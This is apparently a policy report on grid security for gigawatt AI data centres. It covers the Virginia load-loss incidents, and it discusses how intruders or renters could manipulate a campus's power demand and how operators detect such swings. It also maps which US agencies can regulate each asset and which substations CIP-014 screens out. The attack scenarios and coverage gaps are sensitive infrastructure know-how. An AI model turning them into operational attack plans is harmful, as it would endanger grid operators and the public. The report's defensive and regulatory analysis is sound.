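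| Grid recovery | Frequency back to 60 Hz in about four minutes | Imbalance back within limits in nine minutes |
| Return of the demand | Hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

After a fault, automatic equipment opens the line's breakers and then closes them again, because many faults clear by themselves. In 2024 the fault was permanent, so it recurred each time the breakers closed. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* counts six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 0.07 seconds but cut the area's voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

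The data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, disconnected the lost demand. Some sites count voltage disturbances and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. They stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. The rule makes sense for a single site, since repeated dips may precede a longer outage, but when many neighbouring sites use similar rules, they all disconnect at once.

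The 2026 event followed much the same course. Dominion attributes the broken connection to overheating from badly tightened bolts, in preliminary findings published alongside PJM's account, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The relays and breakers cleared the faults within a twentieth of a second, as designed. About 24 seconds after the line first opened, and after several attempts to restore it, 2,970 MW of demand moved to backup power. That loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid.

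Published figures for the total differ mainly because they measure different things. The early reports of roughly 3 GW probably covered only the first wave. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but demand fell by only 3,869 MW in Dominion's area and by 3,779 MW across the whole of PJM. Some customers may have reconnected between readings, or demand elsewhere may have risen slightly. The best single figure is about 3,800 MW, which both PJM and Dominion use. The exact sequence is less certain, because PJM's chart shows the full drop almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

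Within a minute, PJM went from a slight shortage of power to a surplus of 3,928 MW. Its operators told generators to produce less, while automatic equipment and Dominion's staff disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a network of household sensors recorded the disturbance from Washington to Chicago. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, complained that the data centres were "disconnecting too early". A loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 had already shown that the 2024 event was not a one-off. In September, PJM (2026) reported that David Souder, who runs its system operations, had called the pattern "unsustainable".

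These measurements give a rough idea of how much demand the grid could lose before generators might disconnect. In 2024, frequency rose by a thousandth of a hertz for about every 32 MW of demand lost, and in 2026 for about every 41 MW. NERC's standards generally require protection on eastern generators to keep them connected while frequency is below 60.5 Hz. If these ratios held, demand would have to fall by something like 16 to 21 GW for frequency to reach 60.5 Hz. PJM's large computational loads total less than that today, but PJM forecasts that they could reach 40 GW by 2030.

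The estimate is optimistic about how much lost demand the grid can withstand, for two reasons. Fewer conventional generators may be running on a mild night, so a smaller loss of demand would have the same effect. High voltage could also disconnect equipment near the data centres long before frequency became dangerous across the network. NERC warns that a loss of demand above a certain threshold, which varies by location, can set off cascading outages within seconds.

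### Whether someone could do it on purpose

On the evening of 22 July, McLaughlin reported that the cause was still unknown. Dominion later cited a broken connector and badly tightened bolts. A deliberate drop in demand might leave no such evidence, and PJM's load and frequency readings would look much the same as in an accident. NERC recommends high-speed recorders at large sites, which would show how each site's demand changed. Investigators could identify the controller or person that gave the command only from the data centres' computer logs.

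An attacker could control a data centre's demand most directly through its load-management system, the software that sets how much power the site draws by scheduling computing jobs, limiting the chips' power or moving equipment to batteries and generators. NERC's guideline identifies new routes in through internet-connected control networks and through systems that pay large customers to adjust their power use, but it doesn't estimate the probability of an attack. It recommends that utilities and data-centre companies assess threats to both the site and its point of interconnection, including the chance of cascading effects on the wider grid.

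NERC has ranked this risk below others. Its 2025 white paper on large loads covers seven categories of risk, listed by the American Public Power Association, including physical and cyber security. According to MRO's *Responses due this week on NERC alert related to large load interconnection*, the white paper gives high priority only to long-term planning, operations and balancing, and system stability. This ranking is understandable, since accidents have already shown the physical risks and nobody has recorded an attack. But the categories overlap, because an intruder who made a campus drop its demand would create a balancing and stability problem.

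If an intruder took over the example campus's load-management system and shed its entire 1 GW, frequency across the eastern grid would rise by about 0.03 Hz, judging by the two accidents. That is less than a third of the increase in July 2026. Operators would have to deal with high voltage around the site, but the wider grid would almost certainly cope, so an attacker is unlikely to cause a blackout just by switching off one campus.

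An intruder could do more harm by bringing the demand back after operators have shut down generators to offset a large drop. NERC notes that too few generators might then be available. An accidental return could cause the same shortage, so a safe limit on how fast sites reconnect would protect against both.

The risk also grows if one attacker can reach many sites. Data centres buy UPS controllers, building-management software and scheduling tools from a limited number of suppliers, so an intruder who compromised a supplier's updates might reach several unrelated companies' sites. In July 2026 many sites disconnected from the grid together because their protective settings were similar, although their owners had not coordinated. Compromised shared software could also disconnect many sites at once. A regulator should therefore ask how much demand an attacker could change through a single compromised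 product, as well as how much each campus draws.

### What researchers have tested on real equipment

A paying customer can also change a data centre's demand without breaking into anything. Many facilities rent out their servers, and the power those servers draw depends on what the tenant runs. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) considers an attacker who rents many machines under false identities and makes them work and pause together. Each job would look like ordinary, if inefficient, AI training.

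The researchers first measured how closely a single graphics chip's power follows a commanded pattern. The power followed slow changes well but fast ones badly, which limits what such an attacker could do. They then ran a test on one of the world's twenty most powerful supercomputers, with the institution's permission. Graphics chips weren't yet available, so they alternated several of the machine's conventional processors between high and low load. The voltage in a laboratory about 1 km away, supplied through the same substation, began to rise and fall at the same rhythm.

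The voltage moved by only 0.2 V from peak to trough. If the laboratory had an ordinary 230 V supply, that is less than a thousandth of the normal voltage and far too little to affect equipment. Alexakis and colleagues attribute the small effect to the limited share of the machine that they controlled and to the batteries and flywheels that reportedly support it. The test shows that coordinated computing can produce a measurable electrical effect outside the building, but it does not directly show whether a larger group of machines could endanger a grid, because buffers, converters and imperfect timing may not behave the same way at a thousand times the size.

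Renting enough machines would be difficult. If each chip accounts for 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, an attacker would need more than 60,000 chips to control 100 MW. A provider would need to have that many free in one region and fail to notice that supposedly separate customers were behaving alike. The largest AI campuses mostly serve one company, so outsiders can't rent a large part of them. The equivalent threat at those campuses is an intruder or employee with access to the job scheduler.

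Even without an attacker, power demand at rented facilities may be less steady than their owners assume. Alexakis and colleagues modelled three facilities with the same average demand. When many independent jobs shared the power, total demand swung by 12% of its average from peak to trough. When three large jobs together used 40% of the power at similar but uncoordinated rhythms, the swing was 29%, because their peaks repeatedly lined up. When a single job filled the facility, the swing was 58%. For a facility averaging 1 GW, these swings would be 120 MW, 290 MW and 580 MW.

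### What researchers have only simulated

The evidence for larger effects on the grid comes from computer models. Alexakis and colleagues simulated a data centre with fluctuating demand connected to a standard test network with 16 generators. Generators have automatic controls that damp oscillations and regulate voltage, but each control can act only within limits. The swings in demand pushed some controls to their limits, where they could no longer counter the disturbance effectively. The worst-affected generator responded about nine times as strongly as predicted by a simpler calculation that left out these limits.

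The simulated generators settled into a sustained, bounded oscillation, and the grid did not collapse. The researchers say the oscillation could still lead operators to reduce a generator's output, or trigger protection equipment that disconnects the generator. They had lowered one generator's inertia to make the mechanism easier to see, and real operators could disconnect the site causing the oscillation once they found it. The result is a good reason to include control limits in planning studies, but it is weaker evidence of what an attack would do to a particular grid.

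Another experiment combined real servers with a simulated grid. The researchers measured the current drawn by twenty machines, which used about 9 kW in total, and scaled it up more than 100,000 times to represent a 1 GW data centre on a model of the Saudi Arabian transmission network. This method preserves the behaviour of real power supplies, but it assumes that demand across a gigawatt of equipment would be as closely synchronised as demand across twenty machines in one laboratory. The researchers also deliberately tested a worst case, in which the attacker controlled all of the computing.

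NERC's guideline includes a simulation of a different danger, in which several generators fall out of step with the grid after a data centre drops off and quickly returns. The guideline associates this instability with weak transmission, especially where a data centre and a power plant share limited connections to the rest of the network. If the data centre's demand vanishes, the plant may be unable to send its power elsewhere. The Virginia accidents happened in a strongly connected region, so they don't rule out this instability in other places.

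Small local grids, called microgrids, are even more sensitive. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, August 2026) simulates an attack on a microgrid that links an AI data centre with solar panels and a battery. The attacker sends the AI service unusually demanding requests while altering the settings of the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. Neither action alone destabilised the simulated microgrid. During certain periods, the two together made the inverters' frequency swing by more than 20% of its normal value, whereas the July 2026 event raised the eastern grid's frequency by about 0.15%.

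A real microgrid would probably not keep swinging like that, because protective equipment would normally disconnect it first. The data centre would then probably lose its on-site power, which would harm it much more than the outside grid. The attacker in the study must also have broken into both the inverters' settings and the microgrid's measurements. Anyone can send requests to a public AI service, so the ability to change the inverters' settings is the more important half of the attack, and strict control over who may change them would remove it.

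### Detecting and breaking up a coordinated swing

When demand starts to swing, the operator has to find out which jobs are responsible. Alexakis and colleagues compare the facility's fluctuations with what they would have been without each job. They measure the size of a fluctuation by squaring its distance from the average and adding up the results over time, a quantity that engineers call signal energy. A job's contribution is then:

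Contribution = energy of the job's own fluctuation + 2 × its overlap with all the other jobs

The overlap is positive when the job's power rises and falls with that of the others, and negative when it moves against them. For example, if two jobs each alternate between 5 MW above and 5 MW below their averages and move together, each contributes 25 + 2 × 25 = 75 units at every instant. If they move in opposite directions, each contributes 25 − 2 × 25 = −25, and their total power is constant. In a simulated facility with 5,040 computing nodes, the method ranked all 3,455 nodes belonging to the three large jobs above every other node.

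The calculation shows what is causing the swing, but not whether anyone intended it. An operator who treated every high score as an attack would punish customers for inefficient code. Alexakis and colleagues suggest that customers declare training jobs in advance, so that the operator can compare what they declared with the power they use.

Once the operator knows which jobs are involved, the software can slow some of them slightly so that they share a common rhythm, then stagger their starts so that one job's peaks fill another's troughs. In the simulation of a hundred synchronised jobs, this cut the typical size of the swing from 30.7 MW to 4.6 MW. In the experiment with real servers and a simulated grid, the software detected the attack within one cycle and reduced the demand swing by 84%, from 199 MW to 31 MW. The frequency swing at a nearby simulated generator fell by 70%.

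It was less effective against three ordinary large jobs, because three blocks of demand can't fill each other's gaps as well as a hundred can. The swing fell from 26.6 MW to 17.3 MW. Irregular timing also weakened it. With 10% variation from cycle to cycle, the reduction in signal energy fell to between 40% and 50%. Slowing jobs also costs money, although the loss was small in a simulation of two distant data centres, which together kept 96.8% of their computing output.

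A harder problem is that the software depends on the operator's own scheduler and measurements. It works against a tenant who has no access to either, but an intruder who controls the scheduler could switch the software off or use the scheduler to synchronise the jobs. Limits in separate equipment, which the scheduler cannot override, would still work.

### How much of an attack the grid would absorb

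Researchers debated a similar threat before AI data centres became so large. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who hijacks internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and switches them on or off together, and concluded that this could cause cascading failures and large blackouts. Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*. They modelled a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points, including the protective equipment that operates as a disturbance spreads. The grid could split into parts or cut off some customers in a controlled way, but it withstood a wide range of attacks without a total blackout.

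The accidents in Virginia largely support the findings of Huang and his co-authors. The eastern grid lost 3,800 MW without warning, and operators restored the balance with time to spare. To cause a regional blackout, an attacker would have to cause considerably more disruption than a badly tightened bolt did. The 2019 study also explains why a simulation that omits protective equipment tends to exaggerate the harm, which matters when reading newer work.

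Data centres change the argument in some respects. An attacker would need about 670,000 air conditioners drawing 1.5 kW each, scattered across many homes, to control as much demand as one gigawatt campus. The campus puts that demand behind one point of interconnection, under the control of a few pieces of software. Some of the protection that the 2019 study relied on, such as automatically disconnecting customers, also helps only when power is short. When demand vanishes, the grid needs generators to reduce output quickly and equipment to bring the voltage down. NERC observes that planners have traditionally prepared for sudden losses of generation, not for losses of demand on this scale.

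Protection can cause harm even when it works. A controlled disconnection that saves the grid leaves some people without electricity, and a generator that disconnects to protect itself may take hours to return. A regulator who counts only total blackouts would miss both kinds of harm.

A requirement should assume that data centres will again suddenly drop several gigawatts of demand, because transmission line faults are routine and the data centres' settings made them respond to faults this way. Deliberate damage to a line could cause the same reaction, whether or not the attacker intended it. An attack that compromises one campus's load-management system is plausible enough to justify protecting that system and limiting its effect on the grid. There is less evidence that an attacker could endanger the grid by raising and lowering demand rhythmically at full scale, since the largest test outside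 a simulation changed a laboratory's voltage by 0.2 V. But ordinary AI training can cause the same kind of swing by accident, so recorders and limits on fluctuation are worth having even without an attack.

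## Which federal body can set and enforce each requirement

No single agency can write a security rule for the example campus's whole power supply. FERC and NERC have authority over the utility's 230 kV lines and substation. On the customer's side, the interconnection agreement matters more than any federal security rule. State regulators oversee the retail sale of electricity to the campus. If the company builds a gas-fired power plant on the site, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may regulate the security of the pipeline that supplies it. If it builds a nuclear reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the reactor. The Department of Energy (DOE) can give orders to several of the companies involved at once, but only in an emergency.

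### How a NERC standard becomes binding

Almost all mandatory security rules for the US grid rest on section 215 of the Federal Power Act. Congress added it in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The section, printed in the U.S. Code as *Electric reliability* (2014), lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, a private body, in 2006. A standard goes through five steps:

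1. NERC appoints a drafting team, made up mostly of people from the industry, and publishes its drafts for comment.
2. The industry votes. NERC sorts voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity users, and a draft normally needs a two-thirds majority after NERC has weighted the segments.
3. NERC's board of trustees, whose members are independent of the industry, adopts the standard, and NERC files it with FERC.
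4. FERC approves the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. Otherwise FERC sends it back to NERC.
5. The standard becomes mandatory on a timetable that FERC approves with it, and regional organisations begin to check compliance.

FERC cannot rewrite a standard, and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. For example, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved that standard unchanged. The standard strengthens the basic cybersecurity rules for grid computers that NERC rates as low impact, which are the majority. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, had objected that utilities would have to detect malicious traffic but would have no adequate duty to act on it, and Haddad had asked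 FERC to send the standard back. FERC replied that the standard already requires incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance.

A NERC review recommended these changes in October 2022. NERC filed the standard in December 2024, and FERC proposed approving it in September 2025 and approved it in March 2026. The process took 41 months, 15 of them at FERC, and utilities then get more time to comply. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about ninefold in 15 months. A standard that names particular attack techniques could therefore be out of date before it takes effect. This is a reason to base standards on results, such as how quickly a utility must detect an intruder.

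Section 215(d)(5) lets FERC order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter" without waiting for NERC to act first. FERC's regulations also let it set a deadline, as it did for computational loads in July 2026. In March 2014, less than a year after the Metcalf shooting, FERC gave NERC 90 days to file a physical security standard. It approved the result, CIP-014, that November. Such an order sets the subject and deadline, but NERC still writes the text and the industry still votes on it. If voters keep rejecting a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can use a special procedure to complete it without their approval.

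### Audits and penalties

NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional entities. The campus's utility would deal with ReliabilityFirst or SERC, depending on the state. The regional entities audit the companies that run the transmission network at least every three years and schedule audits of other companies according to risk. Between audits, companies certify their own compliance and report their own violations.

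NERC or a regional entity can impose a penalty after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. The penalty takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, and the company has 30 days to ask FERC to review it. FERC can also investigate and penalise a company directly, and it can act when a violation is about to happen.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). FERC raised it from $1,544,521 in January 2025 to adjust for inflation, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still showed the new figure in August 2026. At full power, the example campus would use 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so the maximum daily penalty for one violation is about the cost of a day's electricity at $66 per megawatt-hour.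 A violation lasting 90 days could bring a penalty of up to about $143 million.

Actual penalties are usually much smaller, because Congress required them to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of efforts to fix it. In *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm Steptoe calculated a penalty of $17.5 million under FERC's guidelines for a hypothetical data-centre company that broke a standard meant to prevent an event like the loss of 1,500 MW in Virginia in 2024. No such standard existed at the time. A good compliance programme could cut the penalty by half or more.

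### What section 215 leaves out

Congress excluded equipment used in local distribution from section 215, which matters for data centres. FERC does not decide what counts as distribution by voltage alone. It uses seven factors, such as how close the equipment is to retail customers and whether power flows only towards them. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) asked whether this test was workable enough to settle individual cases involving large new customers.

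NERC applies most of its standards to equipment at 100 kV and above, but it generally leaves out lines and substations that branch off the network at a single point and only deliver power to customers. The campus's substation would probably fall under this exception, although it receives power at the same 230 kV as the utility's substation next door. The CIP standards would then cover the utility's relays but not the customer's, a few hundred metres away.

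FERC and NERC also cannot order anyone to build new power plants or transmission capacity, so no reliability standard can require a second supply route to the example campus. A standard can, however, require the utility to guard the existing substation or plan for its recovery.

The most important limit on Section 215 standards is their purpose, which is to provide for "reliable operation". Congress defined this as running the grid so that a sudden disturbance, including a cyberattack, does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. Congress also denied FERC and NERC the power to enforce standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services". An attack that blacked out one campus but left the rest of the grid stable would greatly harm the campus's owner without causing any of the failures in the definition of reliable operation.

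FERC could still approve a requirement to protect a data centre's substation if NERC showed that losing the substation might destabilise the wider grid. That would be hard to show for a single campus, because the eastern grid could probably absorb its sudden loss. It would be easier to show for a substation whose loss could remove several gigawatts of demand at once, or in a region where the resulting high voltage could disconnect other equipment.

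Within these limits, the section applies everywhere in the United States except Alaska and Hawaii, including most of Texas, where FERC has little power over electricity prices. It also covers utilities that are exempt from most of the Federal Power Act. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA, 2025) notes that many cooperatives must obey NERC's standards even though Congress excluded the great majority of them from most of the Act. Choosing a site in a cooperative's territory therefore does not by itself exempt the substation of a campus's utility from the CIP standards.

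### Whether a data centre is a "user" of the bulk power system

Section 215 requires "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system to obey the standards that apply to them. FERC's regulations require each of them to register, as Henry and Quigley (2026) remind operators of large sites in *Texas RE Update*. NERC registers entities by function, and none of the fourteen functions Henry and Quigley list is for a customer. A data-centre company may still have to register because of other things it owns, for example as a generator owner if it has a large power plant, or as a distribution provider if it operates wires between the transmission system and other customers.

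FERC treated owning grid equipment differently from being a customer in a case about a uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The plant once needed about 2,000 MW, twice as much as the example campus, but it had been on standby since 2001 and used about 45 MW. The DOE office that owned it also had a 345 kV switchyard that carried about 450 MW. In 2008, FERC agreed with NERC that the office should register as a transmission owner, transmission operator and distribution provider. NERC also wanted to register it as a load-serving entity, a category for companies that obtain electricity for customers, because contractors and tenants used power on the site. FERC's *Order Granting Appeal of Electric Reliability Organization Compliance Registry Determination* (2012) rejected this, finding that the office was buying electricity for the government's own needs and was not selling a service to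 its tenants.

The case shows that a large customer can come under NERC's rules because of the equipment it owns. FERC did not have to decide whether buying large amounts of electricity makes a company a user, and it had avoided the question before. In 2006, the utility Southern California Edison asked FERC to define "user", arguing that companies could not otherwise know who had to comply. FERC declined in *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), saying it would consider the term's scope case by case as it reviewed particular standards.

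A lawyer could argue from the wording that a data centre is a user, because a campus that takes 1 GW directly from a 230 kV network uses that network in the ordinary sense of the word. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) quotes the phrase "all users, owners and operators" and raises the possibility that FERC could regulate directly connected customers. Congress also listed users separately, so the term should include some companies that neither own nor operate the grid. The section's purpose supports the same reading, because data centres in Virginia removed 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026 without owning any of the transmission network.

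A lawyer could argue that "users" excludes retail customers, because the word would still cover traders who buy transmission service and use the grid without owning it. Elsewhere in section 215, Congress told NERC to spread its costs fairly among "end users", which FERC understands to mean retail consumers. Congress could have used the same phrase when it listed who must obey the standards, if it had wanted to include consumers. The other side would answer that an end user is one kind of user.

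Past practice supports the narrower reading. Steptoe notes that registration has almost always been based on owning or operating power plants or transmission equipment. NERC (2026) called the registration of customers' equipment "unprecedented", though it pointed out that a single site can exceed 1 GW. The broad reading also needs a limit, since every household uses the bulk power system in some sense. NERC's solution is to register only sites large enough to affect the grid. According to the compliance company Certrec, NERC asked FERC to refer to its full authority over users in future actions, but added that standards need not extend as far as that authority.

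State officials have made a broader objection in response to a plan DOE sent to FERC on the terms for connecting large customers to the grid. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners told FERC that states have authority over the connection of retail customers of any size and that FERC had never claimed that authority, Utility Dive reported. The state consumer advocates' association, NASUCA (2025), called the plan an unprecedented extension of federal jurisdiction. The objection has less force against a rule about how a connected site behaves during a disturbance, because such a rule rests on section 215.

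A gigawatt campus connected directly to the transmission network probably counts as a user, but this is less certain for a data centre that receives its power through a local distribution system. FERC's own opinion may not settle either case, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret ambiguous laws themselves rather than defer to the agency. Even if both count as users, FERC could approve rules that stop a data centre from harming the grid, including cybersecurity rules for its grid-facing systems, but the limits on purpose would still prevent it from protecting the data centre's supply for the owner's sake.

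### Transmission service and the states

FERC has separate authority over the prices and terms of interstate transmission. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify or change their rules for serving large customers. In its announcement, FERC listed five subjects for reform, including technical studies, costs and on-site generation, but not security.

The June orders set out fairly clearly where federal authority stops. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) explains that FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service on behalf of large customers and over the studies that determine which upgrades the network needs. It left the states in charge of retail sale terms, which companies may sell to a data centre, and the siting and construction of the project. The law firm White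 & Case adds that FERC expressly declined to claim any new authority over connecting large customers.

FERC also avoided deciding whether a data-centre company can itself be a transmission customer, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*. The answer affects how a security condition would apply to the campus. If the company buys transmission service itself, PJM's terms can bind it directly. If the utility buys the service for the company, it may have to pass the condition on through its own contract, and the state commission may have a say in that contract.

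States can do some things that section 215 forbids FERC to do. Congress preserved their power to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service within their borders, as long as they do not contradict a NERC standard. New York can go further and set rules that make service more reliable within the state, as long as those rules do not make it less reliable elsewhere. If NERC or an affected company challenges a state's action, FERC has 90 days to decide whether it conflicts with a federal standard.

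A state commission could require a utility to serve a gigawatt campus from two separate substations if the state legislature has given it that power. It would also have to decide whether the campus or all of the utility's customers should pay. The drawback is that a company could face different rules in each state. Many commissions also have little authority over cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which often answer to their own boards.

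### Emergency powers of the Department of Energy

The *FAST Act* (2015) made DOE the lead federal agency for cybersecurity in the energy sector. DOE shares intelligence with companies, runs exercises and pays for research. The same law added section 215A to the Federal Power Act, which gives DOE strong powers in an emergency, but DOE does not write permanent security standards for utilities.

Once the President identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order whatever emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary, without notice or a hearing. The U.S. Code defines such an emergency as the occurrence or imminent danger of a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that seriously affects critical parts of the grid. The orders can bind NERC, a regional entity, or any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure.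 That term covers parts of the bulk power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

An order lasts up to 15 days, and the President must confirm in writing that each renewal is needed. Keeping one in force through a 60-day transformer repair would take three renewals. A company does not commit a violation if obeying the order makes it break a NERC standard. If it cannot recover its costs through its normal prices, FERC must provide another way to recover those that were substantial and prudent.

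Under section 215A, DOE designates facilities that are critical to the defence of the United States and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. Any electric infrastructure that serves such a facility is "defence-critical electric infrastructure", unless the facility's owner or operator owns or operates it. The term includes local distribution lines, which section 215 excludes.

The definition is not limited to government property, so DOE could probably designate a private AI data centre that did important military work. The utility's substation outside the campus would then be defence-critical, and DOE could order measures to protect it during a declared emergency. The data centre's owner or operator would have to pay the full extra cost, which removes the utility's objection to spending other customers' money on one site. Designation prepares the government to respond to an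 attack, but it does not require the utility to protect the substation beforehand by building a wall or buying a spare transformer.

DOE can also act without the President under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order companies to generate or deliver power during a shortage or other emergency. The FAST Act protects companies that comply, even if a court later cancels the order. These orders can help keep electricity flowing, but they are a poor tool for security because they address a shortage after it has begun or become likely.

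### Incident reports, reactors and pipelines

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes warnings and helps companies find weaknesses, but it cannot order a private utility or data centre to fix them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 strengthened its role in collecting information. Companies covered by the law will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief*.

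The duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for completing it, and moved its target to May 2026. Contract drafters would need to confirm the rule's status before relying on it. As proposed, it would cover most large companies in critical sectors, including the major cloud providers. Utilities must already report disturbances and cyber incidents to DOE and under NERC's standards. A data-centre company that is not a registered entity generally has no such duty, so regulators might learn of an intrusion into its load-management system only if the company chose to tell them.

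A reactor beside the campus would come under much stricter rules. The NRC requires the owners of nuclear power plants to have armed guards, control access and protect important computers from attack. They must defend against a design basis threat, which the NRC defines, but they need not design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States.

NRC security rules exist to prevent the release of radiation and the theft of nuclear material. If intruders appear, the safest response may be to shut down the reactor, even though the data centre campus would lose its power. The NRC's authority does not extend to the servers or, generally, to the grid beyond the plant. FERC and the NRC have divided responsibility for the cybersecurity of equipment at nuclear sites so that each system follows one agency's rules. A contract for a reactor beside a data centre should state which agency's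 rules apply to each system.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of gas pipelines. After criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's office network in 2021 and the company shut down its fuel pipeline, TSA issued cybersecurity directives to operators of pipelines it considers critical. The directives require operators to report incidents, limit access to their control systems and test their defences. They expire unless TSA renews them, and in November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace them. TSA's guidelines on physical security are voluntary.

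A short pipeline that supplies only one data centre might not be on TSA's list, even if the campus depends on it completely. The gas industry also has no equivalent of NERC to set industry-wide reliability standards and penalise violations. A company that installs gas turbines to avoid relying on the utility's substation may therefore depend on a pipeline with fewer security requirements than the substation.

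### Authority over each part of the campus

The table applies these rules, as of early December 2026, to the example campus with a gas-fired plant and a reactor added. "No general federal rule" means that owning the equipment does not by itself make a data centre subject to a federal security rule. A site may have other duties, for instance under a government contract.

| Asset | Authority | Binding security rule today | Gap |
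|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's 230 kV lines and substation | FERC, NERC and the regional entity | CIP standards, stricter for sites more important to the grid | No duty to protect one customer's supply or build a second route |
| PJM and utility control rooms | FERC, NERC and the regional entity | CIP standards | Authority over the control room does not extend to the data centre's own computers |
| Local distribution lines | The state, or the board of a cooperative or city-owned utility | Varies by state | Section 215 excludes them |
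| Customer's substation, UPS and backup generators | Mainly the interconnection agreement; possibly FERC, if the campus is a "user" | No general federal rule | The agreement may not mention security |
| Load-management system and job scheduler | The same | No general federal rule | Misuse could change demand by hundreds of megawatts |
| On-site gas-fired plant | FERC and NERC, if its owner must register; the state for siting | CIP standards, if they apply to the plant | Plants that mainly supply the campus may not qualify |
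| Gas pipeline | TSA | Cybersecurity directives for pipelines that TSA considers critical, while in force | Smaller pipelines; voluntary physical security |
| Nuclear reactor | NRC | Physical and cybersecurity rules | The rules protect people from radiation and do not guarantee power |
| Incident reports from the data centre | CISA | Duties under the 2022 law, once the final rule takes effect | Reports do not require anyone to fix a weakness |
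| Critical or defence-critical equipment in an emergency | DOE, after a written decision by the President | Orders lasting up to 15 days, which DOE can renew | No permanent duty to protect the equipment beforehand |

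## Protecting substations, lines and transformers from physical attack

CIP-014 is the NERC standard for protecting whole substations from physical attack. It covers only substations whose loss could destabilise the grid, so utilities must first assess which of their substations need protection under the standard. FERC approved a new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report. The same order approved the retirement of CIP-014-3 (summarised in FERC, 2026). The new version changes how utilities assess their substations but changes little about what they must do afterwards.

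### Which substations the standard considers

The standard begins with a screen based on voltage and the number of lines, using the criteria below from NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-014-2*. NERC decided not to widen these criteria in the latest version, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

A station operating at 500 kV or more meets the screening criteria automatically. A station operating at 200 to 499 kV meets them if it connects to at least three other stations at 200 kV or higher and scores more than 3,000 points. Each line to another station adds 700 points if it runs at 200 to 299 kV and 1,300 points if it runs at 300 to 499 kV. Lines below 200 kV add no points.

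| Lines at the station | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 230 kV (the example campus) | 3 × 700 = 2,100 | Outside |
| Four at 230 kV | 4 × 700 = 2,800 | Outside |
| Five at 230 kV | 5 × 700 = 3,500 | Inside, if they reach three other stations |
| Two at 345 kV | 2 × 1,300 = 2,600 | Outside |
| Two at 345 kV and one at 230 kV | 2,600 + 700 = 3,300 | Inside, if they reach three other stations |
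| Three at 345 kV | 3 × 1,300 = 3,900 | Inside, if they reach three other stations |

The screen therefore excludes the utility substation that supplies the example campus. It also excludes a station with two 345 kV lines, although either line could supply the whole 1 GW if its conductors could carry about 1,700 amperes. The weights roughly follow the power that a line typically carries at each voltage, so the score reflects how much power can pass through a station but not how much demand depends on it.

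A station can also pass the screen if grid planners identify it as critical to certain operating limits that keep the wider network stable, or as essential to meeting a nuclear plant's requirements for grid service. The utility's substation might qualify under the nuclear criterion if the campus's owner built a reactor on the site.

### The risk assessment

Engineers then simulate the loss of each station that passes, looking for instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid into parts, or cascading failures. Under CIP-014-3, a utility repeats this assessment every 30 months if the last one found a critical station, and every 60 months if it did not. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) explains that CIP-014-4 sets a single interval of 36 months and requires each utility to write down its method.

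The June draft of NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025) called for steady-state simulations, which show where power flows and voltages settle after a station is lost, and dynamic simulations, which follow the grid through the first seconds. Engineers would run both at high and low demand. They would assume that the attack disables the station's relays and communications, so that breakers elsewhere have to clear the fault, usually more slowly.

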